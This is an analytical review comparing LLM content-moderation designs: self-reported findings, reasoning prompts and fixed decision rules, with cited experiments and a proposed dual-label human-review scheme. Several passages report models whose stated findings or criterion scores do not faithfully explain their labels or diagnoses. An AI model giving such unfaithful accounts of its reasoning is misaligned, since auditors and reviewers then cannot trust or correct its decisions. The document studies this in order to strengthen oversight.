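Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests self-report, a reasoning instruction and a fixed rule on the same content under the same policy, so this comparison relies on partial tests, some from outside content moderation. In the table, "guaranteed" means a statement follows from how the design works, "experiment" means at least one experiment supports it, and "unknown" means nobody seems to have tested it.

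| | Self-report | Reasoning instruction | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Experiment: findings can be false or misapply the policy | Unknown: tests mostly score labels | Experiment: false findings remain |
| Entailment | Experiment: often holds, but can fail | Experiment: fails less often in stronger models | Guaranteed |
| Causal faithfulness | Experiment: varies widely by task | Experiment: improves when the model answers subquestions separately | Guaranteed from findings to label; unknown from post to findings |
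| Accuracy | Experiment: written reasons add little on standard benchmarks | Experiment: detailed policies help some models and not others | Experiment: helps some models and hurts others |
| Cost | Experiment: written reasoning is slow | Guaranteed: every call has a longer prompt | Guaranteed: the rule costs almost nothing, but each separate question adds a call |
| Changing the policy | Guaranteed: no retraining if the policy is in the prompt. Experiment: rewording can change labels unexpectedly | As for self-report | Guaranteed: a new rule can run on old findings if the questions stay the same |
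| Unforeseen cases | Unknown: the model may depart from the policy, sensibly or not | Unknown, for the same reason | Guaranteed: the rule applies as written, even when the result is absurd |

### Two tests of accuracy

The closest thing to a three-way test is *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026), which classified posts under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which prohibits incitement to hatred. Rulemapping turns a statute into a tree of yes/no questions. An LLM answers the questions at the ends of the branches, and fixed logic combines the answers. The paper compared this method with a bare yes/no prompt and a prompt that described the same structure in words.

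One example post calls ethnic Germans subhuman and says they should be wiped out. The offence requires an attack, a protected target and a statement likely to disturb the public peace. The post meets the first two conditions, but von Cossel argues that it fails the third because ethnic Germans are the majority and don't face a realistic threat of exclusion. A model that judges the post as a whole may flag it because it is vile, an error von Cossel calls "scope drift".

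With the tree, 80–86% of the posts that the system flagged were illegal, depending on the model, and it caught 82–89% of the illegal ones. With unconstrained prompting, only 34–49% of the flagged posts were illegal. The tree's logic may not explain all of this large improvement, because experts also choose legal commentary to accompany each question, and that would help a model however the answers were combined. Unconstrained prompting doesn't test self-report either, since the model isn't asked for findings. Von Cossel also has ties to the Rulemapping Group, and courts and law firms already use the method commercially.

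*To Jev or Not?* gives much less reason to expect a fixed rule to improve accuracy. It tested ten models on four hate speech datasets. Each model labelled the posts directly and also answered separate questions, and a rule converted those answers into a second label. Both prompts contained the same definition and rule, so the direct condition resembles a reasoning instruction, except that the model didn't write down any findings. The computed label was significantly better than the direct label in 20% of the comparisons and significantly worse in about 37%.

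The table gives macro-F1 for four of the models, with the direct label first and the computed label second.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897, 0.895 | 0.682, 0.683 | 0.776, 0.720 | 0.976, 0.978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858, 0.851 | 0.691, 0.627 | 0.677, 0.622 | 0.974, 0.950 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.479, 0.534 | 0.220, 0.578 | 0.416, 0.456 | 0.483, 0.411 |
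| Decider | 0.586, 0.552 | 0.801, 0.707 | 0.677, 0.706 | 0.730, 0.390 |

For GPT-6 Sol, the rule made almost no difference except on HateXplain, where the model lost more than five points. The researchers couldn't confirm which definition HateXplain's annotators had used, so they substituted one from earlier work. A classifier could apply that definition perfectly and still disagree with the annotators, so some of the loss may come from a mismatch between the rule and the reference labels rather than from worse reading of the posts. The smaller models' losses are harder to explain this way. Decider, a model built to choose between fixed answers, lost 34 points on HateCheck.

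The two studies may differ because they use different policies. Section 130 is far from the everyday idea of hate speech, so a model that relies on that idea will flag too much. The four datasets are closer to it, so a rule has less to correct.

Two related results are also mixed. *PL-Guard* (2026) combined findings using probabilistic rules and let through fewer unsafe responses than an LLM judge, but it refused more harmless requests. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) classified court decisions by first identifying the types of argument in them. It scored 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best model that predicted the label directly. A small neural network combined the arguments, so the result supports having a classifier state its findings, but it doesn't support combining them with a fixed rule.

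### Conclusions that models fail to draw

The "Findings" section of a radiology report describes what is visible in a scan, and the "Impression" section gives the diagnoses. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the diagnoses followed from the findings in chest X-ray reports written by seven models. An LLM converted the findings into a list of yes/no values, and the logic solver Z3 worked out which diagnoses those values entailed under medical rules that clinicians had reviewed.

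If E is the set of diagnoses that the findings entail and D is the set that the report states, the two scores are

soundness = |E ∩ D| / |D|, completeness = |E ∩ D| / |E|.

Soundness is the share of the model's stated diagnoses that its own findings support. Completeness is the share of supported diagnoses that the report states, so one minus completeness is the share it omits.

The published completeness scores imply that this rate is between 2.8% and 16.1%, but those scores don't fit the definition of completeness. Recall in the same results is far lower, though the two should be equal if both use the solver's conclusions as the reference. The published scores almost exactly match one minus the share of all checked diagnoses, including irrelevant ones, that the model missed. Suppose the solver checks ten diagnoses, the findings entail two, and the report states one of these. The model has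 missed half of the entailed diagnoses, but this calculation gives a completeness of 90%.

| Model | Failure rate from published completeness | Failure rate from recall |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 2.8% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 6.1% | 45.7% |
| Lingshu-32B | 7.8% | 57.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | 9.0% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 10.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.7% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 16.1% | 80.0% |

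The last column fits the definition. If it is right, even the best model left out more than a quarter of the diagnoses that its own findings entailed. A moderation classifier would make the same error if it answered yes, yes and no to the harassment questions and then wrote "no violation". Harassment has one label and three findings, so such failures should be rarer there, but a self-report design does not prevent them.

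Singh and colleagues also tried deleting every diagnosis that the written findings didn't support. On two datasets with known diagnoses, precision rose by between 0.2 and 17.8 points, but recall fell by between 1.0 and 9.2 points, so some of the deleted diagnoses were correct. The models may have based these on something in the image that they left out of the findings, or they may have guessed correctly.

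The solver's guarantee also depends on the conversion from text to logic, which treats any finding that the report doesn't mention as absent. Experts found no errors in 100 conversions, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Verdicts and criterion scores

LLM judges often score an answer on several criteria before they give an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how well the scores explained the verdicts. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then chose the better answer. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the verdict from the five scores, and calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts it left unexplained.

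| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as implicit bias, which goes too far. The prompt tells the judges to consider how much each criterion matters in the domain, so a judge that follows it may weigh style heavily for a poem and hardly at all for a proof. One equation for all the questions can't capture this. When software fails to extract a verdict, the researchers record "no preference", which also adds noise.

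The equation would also give misleading results for the harassment policy, because it allows for interactions between only two criteria at a time and "A and B and not C" involves three. If all eight combinations of findings were equally common, the equation would leave 14% of the variation in labels unexplained even for a classifier that applied the rule perfectly. A platform with a decision rule can more simply measure the share of posts on which the classifier's label differs from g(f).

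Feuer and colleagues' other result is more worrying for a fixed rule. Scores on most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93, as though each judge had made one overall assessment and used it for all five criteria. Safety and conciseness have little to do with each other, even though good answers tend to be good in several ways. If a content classifier did the same, its answers to A, B and C would mostly repeat its overall assessment of the post, and computing the label from them would add little.

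### Separating the questions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make stated reasoning more faithful by having a model break questions into subquestions. The study used one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single response. In *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a separate call, and a final call used the answers to choose a label.

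| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Decomposition in one response | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change after a misleading cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Inserted mistakes changed the final answer about three times as often with either kind of decomposition as without it, so the answer depended more on the stated steps. Decomposition across separate calls also protected the model from misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, while decomposition in one response made the model more susceptible to them.

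Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, but it still beat few-shot prompting without reasoning (79.7%). A fixed rule goes further and replaces the final model call with code. Decomposition's protection against cues may not carry over to moderation, because it relies on subquestions that leave the cue out, and every question about a post has to include the post, along with any cue in it.

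### What structured findings cost and save

Code needs findings in a fixed format to compute a label, and the format can affect the model's answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON, which puts each answer under a named key. Stricter formats generally hurt performance on mathematics and logic puzzles. On classification tasks they did little harm and sometimes helped, perhaps because they limited the possible answers.

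Some of the loss in accuracy came from the order of the JSON keys. On a task that involved joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it could not reason first. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer feature that enforces a complete schema. It scored 91.7% on school mathematics, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the letter task, compared with 83.1% in free text. These models are at least two years old, and the size of the loss has probably changed. A platform could collect its findings by having the model reason in ordinary text and then convert the result into fields, which gave nearly the same accuracy as free text.

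The number of calls affects cost more than the format does. A label-only classifier such as LeanGuard is the cheapest, but it leaves no findings to audit. Models that only choose between specified answers are a possible compromise. In *To Jev or Not?*, the best such model offered as a paid service came within 1.6 points of the best commercial LLM on HateCheck, at about 97% lower cost. Splitting a decision into three calls would reduce that saving.

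Structured findings can also save reviewers time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the general policy rule, and a third had the relevant words marked with tags such as "target" and "dehumanising comparison".

The general rule made no difference to speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. With the tags, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. All of those who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar material. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags. Only 8% had consistently used the general rule, compared with 60% for the tags.

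Human annotators wrote the correct explanations, and the researchers deliberately gave 20% of the posts wrong ones. Half of those posts broke a rule and half didn't. They didn't use model-written tags because even the best available model, the slot-filling one described earlier, made too many mistakes. The experiment therefore shows how useful mostly accurate explanations are to a reviewer. It isn't evidence for a fixed rule over self-report, because either design can mark words in a post.

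### Changing the policy

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) accepts that a policy in a prompt is easy to edit but argues that such prompts are not stable enough to use alone. *Case as Judge* also warns about the effects of small changes in wording.

Accuracy may not show the effect of editing a prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether answers to 600 questions were correct. More detailed prompts made the judges less lenient by up to 28.9 percentage points, but accuracy rarely changed much. After a moderation team rewrites its policy, its classifier could remove more harmless posts and miss fewer harmful ones with no change in accuracy.

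Replaying old findings avoids this problem when only the rule changes. But if the team rewords question C, it is editing a prompt again, and the answers can change in unintended ways.

### The case for free judgment

A fixed rule can produce a label that anyone who read the whole post would reject. Suppose Dana Whitlock's friends write: "Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road bakery asked us to roast her for her fortieth. Her scones could sink a ferry, and she sings like one." The findings are that the post targets a private person, demeans her, and doesn't quote abuse in order to report it. The rule therefore removes the post, even though it is a birthday joke that she asked for.

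The opposite error is more dangerous. "Dana Whitlock sleeps above the bakery, and the back door doesn't lock" contains no insult or explicit threat. If a classifier interprets question B narrowly, it answers no, and the rule leaves the post up.

A model that can choose any label might get both posts right. Policy writers can't list every exception in advance, but a capable model can use its general knowledge to judge what the policy was for. GPT-5.6 Luna's direct labels agreed with human annotators more often than its computed ones on all four datasets, which is consistent with this. Singh and colleagues' filter deleted correct diagnoses, which also suggests that a model's conclusions can be better than its written findings.

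The freedom to depart from the written rule also allows scope drift, and people can exploit that freedom. An abuser could begin a real attack with "Dana asked us to say this". An auditor who sees only that the label departs from the rule can't tell whether the departure corrects a gap in the policy or reflects a different definition of harassment. When a fixed rule removes the birthday post, an auditor can easily trace the removal to the policy's lack of an exception for consent. The policy team can then decide whether to add one.

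### Recording both labels

A platform can keep the advantages of a fixed rule and still learn from the model's free judgment by calling the model twice. In one call, the model receives the policy and the post and returns only a label. In the other, it returns findings without seeing the first label or the rule, and code applies the rule to those findings to compute a second label. The calls need to be separate because a model that has just written "violation" may report findings that fit that label.

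The computed label takes effect unless a person overrules it. If the free label could overrule it automatically, the label that takes effect would no longer have to follow from the findings. When the two labels differ, the post goes to a reviewer, who also needs to work out why they differ.

| Post | Free label | Computed label | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting post, with C recorded as yes | violation | no violation | The free label ignores the exception |
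| Reporting post, with C recorded as no | no violation | violation | The finding on C is false |
| Birthday post | no violation | violation | The policy has no exception for consent |

Suppose the labels differ on 40 of 1,000 posts, and reviewers find the computed label wrong on 25 of them and the free label wrong on the other 15. The platform has corrected 25 decisions by having people read 4% of the posts.

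On the other 960 posts, the labels are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 0.4 posts per 1,000. But the errors may not be independent, because both calls read the same post and may use the same model. If both misread sarcasm on 20 of the 960 posts, there would still be 40 disagreements, and checking them would not reveal those 20 errors.

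Work on LLM judges suggests that shared errors are common. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that one judge's scores left 83% of the variation in human ratings of task quality unexplained, and that combining all the judges still left 55% unexplained. Some of that variation is probably inconsistency among the human raters, but adding judges clearly wasn't a substitute for human ratings. Using a different model for the free label should therefore help somewhat, but agreement still wouldn't prove that a label is correct.

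The platform also has to check a random sample of the 960 posts on which the labels agree. If 20 of them are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 89% chance of including at least one. If reviewers find no errors in the sample, as many as 26 of the 960 could still be wrong at the 95% confidence level. Reading the sample and the 40 disagreements would take about 42 minutes at the 18 seconds per post that the Snapchat moderators averaged.
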